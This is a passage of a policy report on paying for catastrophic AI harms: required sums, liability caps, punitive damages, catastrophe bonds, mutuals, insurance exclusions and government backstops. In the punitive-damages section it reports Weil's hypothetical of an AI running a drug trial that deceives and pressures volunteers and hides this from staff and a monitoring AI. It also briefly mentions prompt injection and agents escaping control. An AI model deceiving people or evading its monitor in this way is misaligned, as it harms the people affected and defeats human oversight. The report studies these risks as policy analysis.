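The 1-in-200 loss depends mostly on cyber misuse, first on whether its chance is above 0.5% and then on how much it costs. The expected shortfall depends almost entirely on mass-casualty misuse, about which the assessors know least. This is the main practical argument for basing the provision on the 1-in-200 loss. Hired attackers can test the defences against hijacking, and past cyberattacks give some idea of the cost, but nobody can say whether the estimated 0.01% chance of mass-casualty misuse should be 0.1%.

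The cost of a shared fault affects the premium but not either total. The time to fallback affects both totals, and it is the only input the developer and its customers can measure themselves.

### Floors, review dates and credits

A minimum sum protects against a formula that leaves out a dangerous scenario. State laws treat more than $1 billion of damage in one incident as catastrophic, so a regulator could require at least $1 billion for any model that outside testers find to have dangerous skills, however few its customers. The first stage would then require at least $1 billion even if the developer proved that hijacking had become ten times less likely.

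A minimum set in dollars goes out of date unless the law says when to revise it. Companies that drill on federal land in the United States must post bonds to pay for cleaning up their wells. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* reports that in 2023, the last year under the old minimums, about 1,500 bonds covered 110,000 wells. The bonds averaged $3,873 a well, while the estimated clean-up cost was $71,000 a well. At the end of 2021, at least 15,913 wells on federal and tribal land had no owner to clean them up.

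A yearly review would be too slow for a product that can double its customers in a quarter. If the agent grew from 300 to 600 customers in that time, the interruption loss would rise to $1.2 billion while the provision was still based on $600 million. Weil proposes yearly policies that insurers reassess early after a large change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish the weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. Insurers that cover workplace injuries already base premiums on estimated payroll and correct the bill at the end of the year. AI insurers could do the same with customer numbers.

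The pricing literature mostly skips the question of whether a good safeguard should reduce the premium or the sum. Nuclear and cyber insurers discount the premium. Reducing the sum is riskier because it takes away money that victims would need if the safeguard failed, so the sum should fall only when a safeguard limits the damage itself. If a control outside the model prevented a hijacked agent from reaching more than a few outside systems, and testers confirmed it, the cost of cyber misuse might fall from $2 billion to $1.2 billion and the provision by $800 million. Safeguards that only make misuse less likely should mostly earn a lower premium.

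Assessors also have to distinguish between kinds of protection. Trout and colleagues use the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Some designs separate outside text from the agent's commands, which works however clever the attacker is, while others look for suspicious text, which a sufficiently inventive attacker can disguise. Trout and colleagues suggest auditing in two rounds, with time for repairs in between. A company that leaves faults unrepaired would pay more for its cover or lose it.

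*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes tying the price of cover to an independent safety score, called a Catastrophic Risk Index. A developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. Reti and Weil estimate a total annual price of 10% to 14% of the sum covered. On $2.75 billion of cover, a two-percentage-point change in the price would be $55 million a year. No such index exists yet, though several evaluation groups produce results that could go into one.

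### Limited liability with mandatory cover

A law that caps the financial provision limits only what the developer must arrange in advance, and victims can still sue for the rest. A cap on liability instead limits the total that victims can collect. Kierans and colleagues point out that the American nuclear scheme's liability cap does not limit the harm itself.

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed a cap on liability, with compulsory insurance, for Critical AI Occurrences, the paper's term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could identify them by cost, by the kind of technical failure or threat, or by who or what they affect. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they could sue only the developer. Insurers would therefore not have to keep money ready for the same event under the separate policies of a utility, a cloud company and the developer.

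Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what victims get. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion causes $50 billion of harm. With unlimited liability and no insurance, the victims collect at most $10 billion. With liability capped at $20 billion and fully insured, they collect $20 billion. Trout also argues that a cap much above $200 billion would not make companies more careful, because they would respond by doing less, but gives no data for that figure.

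In this account, insurance also helps because the developers who move fastest are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the risk. A premium turns a vague future cost into one they have to pay now, however optimistic they are.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the nuclear model of capped liability. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or through private insurers. A cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent the harm.

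The strength of this objection depends on how rich the developer is. A $20 billion cap costs victims nothing if the developer could never have paid more. But the same cap would excuse a developer worth $2 trillion from $30 billion of a $50 billion loss that it could have paid in full. Trout's condition is that the cap should be well above what the company could pay, which for the richest developers amounts to having no cap. A cap is therefore defensible for smaller developers that carry more insurance than they are worth, but hard to justify for the largest.

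The insurance requirement in Trout's 2025 article would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks, with cover of at least about $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which they normally exclude. Trout contrasts this with a requirement for about $100 million of cover that applies to every developer and deployer and allows exclusions, in which case insurers would exclude the catastrophes. If the law forbade those exclusions but kept the required cover small, insurers might still leave the pricing of catastrophic risks to someone already busy with other work.

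Even the better version would not work on its own. Trout expects insurers to refuse to sell cover much above $500 million unless the AI industry or the government organises the supply. Cover for smaller developers could grow with their activity, much as the dependency part of the formula does.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's alternative addresses catastrophes after which no court could collect damages. Courts would instead award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, after smaller accidents that show how close a catastrophe came.

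In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which is divided among the victims, so each gets $20 million on top of the $100,000.

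Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the formula for one victim's share:

*S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ).*

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, *Cₚ* is this victim's loss and *Cₜ* is the total loss of everyone the developer can compensate. The elasticity *Eₚ* measures how far the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against this kind of injury, and *Eₐ* is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

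Suppose a system harms two people equally, one through deception and the other through a billing error. Precautions that halve the deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, which gives an elasticity of 1. Precautions that halve the billing errors reduce that risk by only 10%, which gives an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. If *N* is $2 billion, the deceived victim receives $1.67 billion and the other $330 million. A developer that fixed only its billing errors would still owe nearly all the punitive damages.

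To estimate *N*, expert witnesses would list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and, if so, the chance that it would do it. They would have to base these estimates on what the developer knew or should have known at the time of release, ignoring the accident that followed. Weil treats the result as a minimum because the list will be incomplete.

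Existing law makes such awards difficult. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss, whereas the award in the drug example is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. Weil's original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests that legislators send part of the money to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for victims.

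Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks the plan might breach the constitutional right to due process and would unsettle all of accident law. Trout adds that small accidents associated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find, that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that a company might decide good lawyers were a safer investment than safety work. Weil replies that every safety rule rests on some estimate of catastrophic risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. The reply is fair, though a regulator can revise a wrong estimate the next year.

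The charge deters a developer only if the developer expects to pay it. If one in ten dangerous systems has a visible accident before a catastrophe, a developer facing the $2 billion award expects to pay only $200 million. Raising the award to $20 billion would correct this but could bankrupt the developer, which the plan was meant to avoid.

Weil accepts that the plan works badly if warning accidents are unlikely. In the discussion around *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that the plan could give companies strong reasons to eliminate warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. This is why the formula depends so heavily on elasticity, the hardest input to measure.

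The plan could also make insurance harder to buy. Trout and colleagues list limiting or banning punitive damages among the ways to make AI liability insurable. Punitive damages for near misses and Trout's capped scheme are both academic proposals that no legislature has enacted.

### Would a large sum shut out smaller companies?

The best evidence comes from oil drilling in Texas, which in 2001 began to require drillers to insure against environmental damage beyond what they could pay themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then committed noticeably fewer violations of water-protection rules, while large drillers' records hardly changed. Many small firms cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study behind these findings, shows that most of the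 lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production stopped, but its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

So the requirement was a barrier to entry, and it mainly kept out firms that had been leaving others to bear the risk. Weil makes the same argument about AI and says that when a premium forces a company to slow down, that is "the system working". This is too optimistic for a market with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, where losing two or three would matter. In the invented case, a start-up with 30 customers and a dangerous model would need $1 billion of cover. Even if insurers sold that much at 6% to 10% of the amount covered, it would cost $60 million to $100 million a year, or at least $2 million per customer.

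Exempting small companies would be worse. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American oil and gas companies often sell their least profitable wells, that the buyers tend to be firms with less revenue, and that wells that have changed hands are less likely to be sealed. If small AI companies were exempt, a large developer could similarly pass a hazardous model to one of them. The floor should depend on the model's tested skills, whoever owns it. A start-up whose model has no dangerous skills would need cover only for faults, interruption and winding down, which comes to $130 million in the invented case.

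### Is a figure like $2.75 billion false precision?

The total would be misleading if read as a measurement, because the inputs were invented and changing one assumption at a time produced totals from $1.15 billion to $4.75 billion. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that insurers would do much better with real data, because AI is likely to be even harder to price than cyber risk, which they handled poorly.

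Trout and colleagues judge the record of cyber insurance more favourably. In a survey of German businesses, losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy. Companies that buy insurance may already be more careful, so the difference is weak evidence that insurers made them safer.

Trout's 2025 article looks at four lines of catastrophe insurance and finds that insurers did reasonably well with dangers they had thought about, such as nuclear accidents, even when data were scarce. They did badly with events nobody had considered, such as terrorism before 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. On this evidence, a long list of rough scenarios is more useful than precise figures for a short one.

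An insurer can work without knowing the true probability. As Weil says, it needs a price it is willing to stand behind, and it can charge more where the evidence is thin. A regulator setting a compulsory sum has no market to test its figure, so it should publish the range, the assumption that most affected the result and the date of the next review. A round number, such as $3 billion, would convey the uncertainty better than $2.75 billion.

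### Does the sum become a licence to harm?

Insurance sometimes makes companies less careful, because a company that has paid for cover may feel that it has already paid for the damage. Trout reports studies in which companies insured against frequent, minor pollution appeared to pollute more. But insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appeared to make companies more careful, which fits the record in Texas.

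The bigger danger is that lawmakers offer companies immunity in return for the provision. Weil and Arnold warn that protecting companies from lawsuits because they met light duties, such as transparency and outside verification, would greatly weaken their reasons to do anything the law did not specify. For the same reason, paying a provision should not protect a company from lawsuits above that amount or from an order to stop, and the company should bear the first part of every loss. If the developer in the invented case had to pay the first $200 million of any claim from its own funds, even a shared fault would cost it half the damage.

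### What about harms too large for any sum?

Money cannot compensate for some harms. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, which discusses disasters such as deepwater blowouts, recommends insurance for losses that money can compensate, together with liability, regulation and risk-based taxes.

Trout's 2024 proposal for uninsurable risks is a tax of this kind. The government would promise to pay for disasters that insurers cannot cover, and developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. The old American fee for nuclear indemnity, by contrast, depended only on a plant's power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce it.

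To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expected 15% of experts to put the risk above 1% and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn most by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to do the same. The government would leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

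In the invented case, mass-casualty misuse would cost $48 billion more than the provision could pay. If the chance of such misuse were 0.01% a year, an annual fee equal to the expected uncovered harm would be $4.8 million, less than the cost of one day's wind-down. If the chance were 1%, the fee would be $480 million, and a regulator who believed the chance was that high should refuse the release rather than charge the fee.

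## Choosing how the money is held and who pays the top layer

A requirement to provide $3 billion helps victims only if the money is available when they claim it. No insurer now sells an AI developer that much cover, so most of the money would have to come from other sources.

### What insurers sell now

CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, a tenth of that sum. Specialist insurers sell smaller policies to companies that build or use AI products. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the reinsurer Munich Re offer up to $50 million. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford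 it, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

Insurers bear most of their AI risk through ordinary business policies. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of this risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither promises cover for AI nor excludes it. Customers cannot count on a silent policy to cover them. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

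Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from policies that are now silent on it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered an optional exclusion for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS. Fewer insurers have withdrawn cover than could. AIG, for example, has secured the option but has no current plans to use it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

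Before its November share sale, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to match the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the filing quoted in the National Law Review. A company selling shares has reason to list every conceivable risk, but this warning matches what insurers and brokers report.

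### Can insurers cover AI at all?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | A failure may come from a flaw that nobody checked for |
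| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can pay | One fault can disrupt many customers at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim of known, bearable size | Claims range from small refunds to very large settlements |
| Frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Little data so far |
| Information | A clear view of the customer's risk | Insurers struggle to check how customers use and control AI |
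| Premiums | A price that covers the risk and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Cover limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some of the harm comes from abusive or biased content |
| Law | Clear rules on what insurers may cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

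CSIS gives two conflicting lists of the three outright failures in the Geneva Association's verdict. One names maximum loss, frequency and information, and the other replaces frequency with average loss. The second is correct because it matches the association's own summary. The difference matters because a shortage of claims would ease with time, and the association expects enough of them in the medium term. Waiting will not reduce the maximum loss or show an insurer what a customer is doing. The association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion.

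CSIS considers lack of information the most fundamental failure, since insurers could fix the others more easily if they could verify a customer's controls. That is right for an AI agent that handles a bank's refunds, but an insurer could not pay for a $50 billion loss even if it knew everything about the risk.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey predict that fears about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that silent cover already protects many companies. They expect AI-specific policies to grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny beginning to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

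Their prediction is plausible for everyday errors, and the first specialist policies support it. Cyber insurance is a much less encouraging precedent for catastrophes. Trout notes that after decades of growth, the vast majority of cyber policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophic attack, although customers clearly want more cover. A thriving AI insurance market could therefore develop and still leave the top layer uninsured.

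### The instruments compared

Developers and governments have at least eight ways to provide the money, and they differ most in who ultimately bears the loss. The costs in this table are annual.

| Instrument | Who bears the loss | How fast it pays | If the developer is bankrupt | Cost to the developer | Added safety scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers and their reinsurers | Months, or years in a dispute | Usually still pays | About 6–10% of the limit for catastrophe cover | Some, if the insurer inspects |
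| Captive insurer | The developer | Quickly, if it holds cash | Pays only what it already holds | Low | Almost none |
| Industry mutual | Its members | Quickly from reserves, slowly from members | Pays if other members can | Premiums, less any surplus returned | Potentially the most |
| Letter of credit | The developer, or its bank if the developer fails | Days | Still pays | The bank's fee | Credit checks only |
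| Trust fund | The developer, in advance | Weeks, once the terms are met | Still pays if legally separate | Lost return on the money | None |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Weeks or years, depending on the trigger | Still pays | An estimated 10–14% | Some, if price depends on safety |
| Charge after an event | Other developers | Years | Pays if the others can | Nothing until the event | Pressure from rivals |
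| Government backstop | Taxpayers, unless they recover it | Depends on the law | Still pays | A fee, or nothing | Only what the law requires |

**Insurance** is the only one of these that developers can already buy from an outsider specifically for AI risks. Its main weakness is that insurers may dispute a large claim. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, and the parties settled only in January 2024, a delay that could have bankrupted a smaller company.

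**A captive** is a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks, and CSIS cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored them. A captive has lower overheads than an outside insurer and can buy reinsurance directly. But suppose a developer puts $300 million into a captive, which issues a $2 billion policy and buys no reinsurance. If the developer goes bankrupt, victims can collect at most $300 million, and less if the captive has lent its money back to the parent. A captive also lacks the independence to criticise its parent's safety work.

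**Letters of credit and trust funds** are the most dependable sources for a known expense such as a wind-down. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a named beneficiary on demand and then recovers the money from the developer. The bank will study the developer's finances but has little reason to study its models. A trust fund holds money the developer has already handed over. If the trust earns 4% and the developer's investors expect 12%, a $500 million fund costs the developer $40 million a year in lost returns.

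**A catastrophe bond** raises the money from investors. In the version Reti and Weil describe for AI, investors pay, say, $500 million into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the separate company releases the money for victims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends. The developer's bankruptcy does not affect the money, because the separate company already holds it.

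Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year, and would demand that 2% plus another four to six times that amount for bearing an uncertain risk. This gives the yearly price of 10% to 14%, or $50 million to $70 million on $500 million. On the same assumption, the trust fund would cost about $50 million a year, including $10 million for the average loss, which the developer would bear itself. The bond's advantage is that the developer does not have to find $500 million on the first day.

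The market would start small, because five developers each paying $10 million a year could together support only $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think it might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds or investors gained confidence. Investors might hesitate because an AI catastrophe could cost them the bond just as their technology shares crashed, whereas a hurricane rarely moves share prices.

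Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only mean that investors could not judge the risk. Trout and colleagues stress that developers know far more about the risk than the market does, and that somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing it. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

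A **mutual** is an insurer that its customers own. Shipowners founded the first of their mutual liability clubs in 1855, when ordinary insurers did not want to cover injured crews or damage to other people's property. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that 12 clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and buy reinsurance that covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion. Beyond that, they can call on one another, up to roughly $9 billion.

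Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring. Companies above a set scale, such as those using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, would have to join. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover the money from any member that had been negligent. This would be much faster than a lawsuit, but it suits frequent errors better than catastrophes, and it needs a law that no legislature has passed.

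A mutual of frontier developers would have far fewer members than the shipping clubs. If ten developers each paid in $50 million a year, they would need six years to gather $3 billion, assuming no claims. Until then they would have to promise further payments, so an early mutual would rely partly on **a charge after an event**. Developers pay nothing under such a charge unless an event occurs, but the money is slow to collect, as in the nuclear scheme. Victims of an AI catastrophe would need someone, probably the government, to advance the money.

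Governments could also collect a levy from all developers before any accident and keep it in a compensation fund. Trout considers this the worst arrangement for safety if the levy is flat. The American oil spill fund, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout would accept such a fund only alongside strict regulation.

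### The layered proposal of July 2026

No single instrument covers losses from the first dollar to the worst case, so most proposals combine several in layers. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues outline layered cover for frontier AI catastrophes. They suggest that, in addition to ordinary insurance, this cover could come from a mutual, catastrophe bonds, liability that passes to the rest of the industry if the responsible developer cannot pay, and a government backstop at the top.

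Their tower has no settled amounts, and they label its proportions as illustrative. The figures of about $500 million for private insurers and $13 billion for the industry in the same discussion describe American nuclear power. CSIS presents similar numbers as the report's sketch of an AI version, which could mislead a reader into thinking they were calculated for AI. For AI itself, Trout and colleagues think insurers could cover AI agents up to billions of dollars per company by 2030 if the industry cooperates, and they treat losses above about $50 billion as all but uninsurable by conventional private markets. Afroze also proposes layers for AI, in which each pool would keep claims up to $50 million, all the pools would share those between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

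The invented developer that needs about $3 billion could fill a tower like this, using the prices above.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Price before any event |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million | The developer | None |
| $200 million to $500 million | Insurers | $18–30 million a year |
| $500 million to $1 billion | Catastrophe bond investors | $50–70 million a year |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | Ten developers, through a mutual that charges them after the event | None, but each must be able to find $200 million |
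| Above $3 billion | The government, if a law commits it | A fee |

A $400 million loss from a faulty update would not go beyond the insurance layer. A $2 billion cyberattack would use up the insurance and the bond and cost each of the ten developers $100 million. If a $50 billion catastrophe bankrupted the responsible developer, the other nine would owe about $222 million each. They would also have to cover the first $200 million of losses or leave victims without it. The government would pay $47 billion.

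The bond layer in the table could by itself use up the whole initial market that Reti and Weil expect for five developers. A regulator that wanted ten such towers could not get them now and would have to rely more on the mutual. Joint charges would then expose more of each developer's money to its rivals' mistakes.

### Does insurance make companies safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers would do little to make AI safer, based on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers had poor data. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers also struggled to learn which defences worked, partly because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes kept findings out of the record so that a victim's lawyers could not use them in court. The insurance limited what customers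 owed but did little to prevent further attacks.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this history but argues that catastrophic accidents are different. An insurer that enters a new market with thousands of small policies can learn from the claims, but one that has promised $2 billion to a single developer has to study how accidents happen and inspect the developer before any accident. Insurers told Trout that they already give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million.

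Trout's best example is the nuclear insurers, who estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. The insurers were right to within about a factor of ten.

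Trout also argues that even crude pricing helps, because an insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one can still charge more to a developer that deploys more, which slows the race somewhat. Cyber insurers have also improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as a second login step.

The nuclear case only partly supports Trout's argument, because regulators also inspected reactors and insurers were not solely responsible for the industry's safety. Trout's survey of the evidence also finds that insurers struggle when technology changes quickly, when claims arrive decades late, as with asbestos, and when criminals cause the loss. All three could apply to AI. Insurers would therefore probably do most to reduce faults, weak security and poor monitoring, and least to stop a determined person from misusing a model. Trout works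 for a company that sells AI insurance, though the research came before the job.

The two sides are closer on policy than their conclusions suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, and Trout agrees that insurers need them. Trout also wants a clear rule that makes developers liable without proof of carelessness, since insurers would then gain more from preventing accidents than from hiring clever lawyers.

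### A mandate that favours a mutual

The $2 billion insurance requirement proposed in Trout's 2025 article, which no legislature has adopted, would also restrict who may provide the cover. It would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength. It would bar captive insurers that cover only their parent company, because otherwise the richest developers would insure themselves and smaller rivals would be unable to find cover.

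Insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, so Trout proposes two ways for developers to comply. They could form a mutual, which would return its surpluses to them and could borrow their engineers. If they couldn't agree to form one, the government could force insurers to share the risk in a joint pool. The pool would charge more, so developers would have good reason to choose the mutual. Trout also finds that most cases in which insurers improved safety involved mutuals.

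A single insurer for the whole industry can keep claims low by keeping the usual standard of care low, because courts applying a negligence rule tend to compare a company with its competitors. The insurer would gain little from research that showed everyone how to be more careful. A mutual under today's negligence rules could therefore end up protecting its members from blame. Trout proposes strict liability, under which the insurer pays regardless of the usual standard.

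Members could also use a mutual to keep out a rival. Trout believes American law already exempts much of the members' cooperation from federal competition rules, but would not allow a mutual to exclude a developer arbitrarily. A regulator would still need to check the fees a mutual charges newcomers.

### Is a backstop a subsidy?

Insured companies tend to take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it with deductibles, inspections and prices based on risk, but a government that promises to pay the top layer often uses none of these.

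Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear scheme, in which private money covers losses first, and point out that it has earned the government a modest profit. The profit is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because no American accident has caused losses close to the top layer.

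Suppose a developer's private cover stops at $3 billion, taxpayers cover losses above that, and a new safeguard would cut the worst-case loss from $50 billion to $25 billion. If the disaster happens, the safeguard saves taxpayers $25 billion and the developer nothing. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1%, the safeguard is worth $25 million a year to taxpayers, but the developer has a financial reason to buy it only if the backstop fee falls by about that much. A backstop with a flat fee or no fee therefore subsidises developers whose accidents could be the most costly.

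The strongest argument for a government backstop is that one already exists in practice. Governments rescue victims and essential companies after a large enough disaster whether or not they promised to, and developers and investors know it. A written promise at least lets a government ask for something in return, such as the security rules, disclosure and fees that Trout and colleagues suggest. They also suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of models' weapons and hacking skills. No private tester could produce these scores, and insurers could use them to set premiums.

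Existing law covers part of the risk. The American terrorism insurance programme applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, and its British counterpart, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. These programmes could help pay for losses from an AI-assisted terrorist attack, but not for losses from a faulty update or an agent that escapes control.

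CSIS wants Congress to prepare an AI backstop in stages, to cover losses beyond what the industry's own money can pay, and argues that it would cost nothing if private insurers proved able to cope. That understates the downside, since a guarantee can encourage risk-taking from the day it begins, even if nobody ever claims on it. By contrast, China's government named AI a priority in March 2026 for specialised insurance and for reserve systems to support it, mainly to speed up adoption.

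### Judging a provision before relying on it

A regulator or customer has to start with the policy wording, because the headline amount is little guide to whether the money would be paid. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly what insurers had published. The researchers warn that their results show what insurers advertise, and that the contract may cover less.

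The **trigger** is what must happen before anyone pays. A bond that waits for a court judgment is accurate but may leave victims without money for years. One that pays on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, is fast but may pay out for the wrong events. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise: the money moves to a neutral holder when the measured event occurs, and the holder pays it out once a court confirms liability. For a government backstop, CSIS wants the law to define the kind of failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies it, to avoid a repeat of the Merck dispute.

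**Exclusions.** An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output reaches much further than one for claims "for" a particular loss, according to Bloomberg Law. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has proposed excluding any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could remove the cover. Some AI policies cover only models the customer has listed, and some exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models. Older exclusions, such as those for war, cyberattacks and bodily injury, also need checking.

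Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company that supplied the model, because such losses could affect thousands of customers at once. The exclusion is sensible for the insurer, but it would leave a hospital without cover for its supplier's failures, which are the ones it is least able to prevent. A regulator would therefore have to make the developer provide for those losses.

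**Who may claim.** A policy that covers only repairs to the developer's own systems would not compensate a town that lost electricity. The terms to check are whether victims can claim directly or must first win a lawsuit, and whether legal costs come out of the same limit. If they do, a $50 million policy that has paid $20 million to lawyers has $30 million left for victims. A trust fund's deed must put victims ahead of the developer's other creditors.

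**Renewal.** Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer releases a model in 2027, lets its policy lapse in 2028 and faces its first lawsuit in 2029, that policy won't cover the lawsuit. This matters most for published weights, which people can misuse long after the developer has stopped earning money from them. A regulator should require notice before any cover ends, and the right to draw on a letter of credit if the developer does not replace it in time.

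**The payer's financial strength.** Checking whether an insurer could pay means getting an independent rating, finding out who reinsures it, and looking at its investments. The reinsurer matters because five insurers that rely on the same one are not five separate sources of money. The investments matter because, as Trout and colleagues warn, a collapse in AI investment would hurt even insurers that had never sold an AI policy, since they own shares and bonds. Similarly, a trust fund that held the developer's own shares would lose its value when the catastrophe happened.
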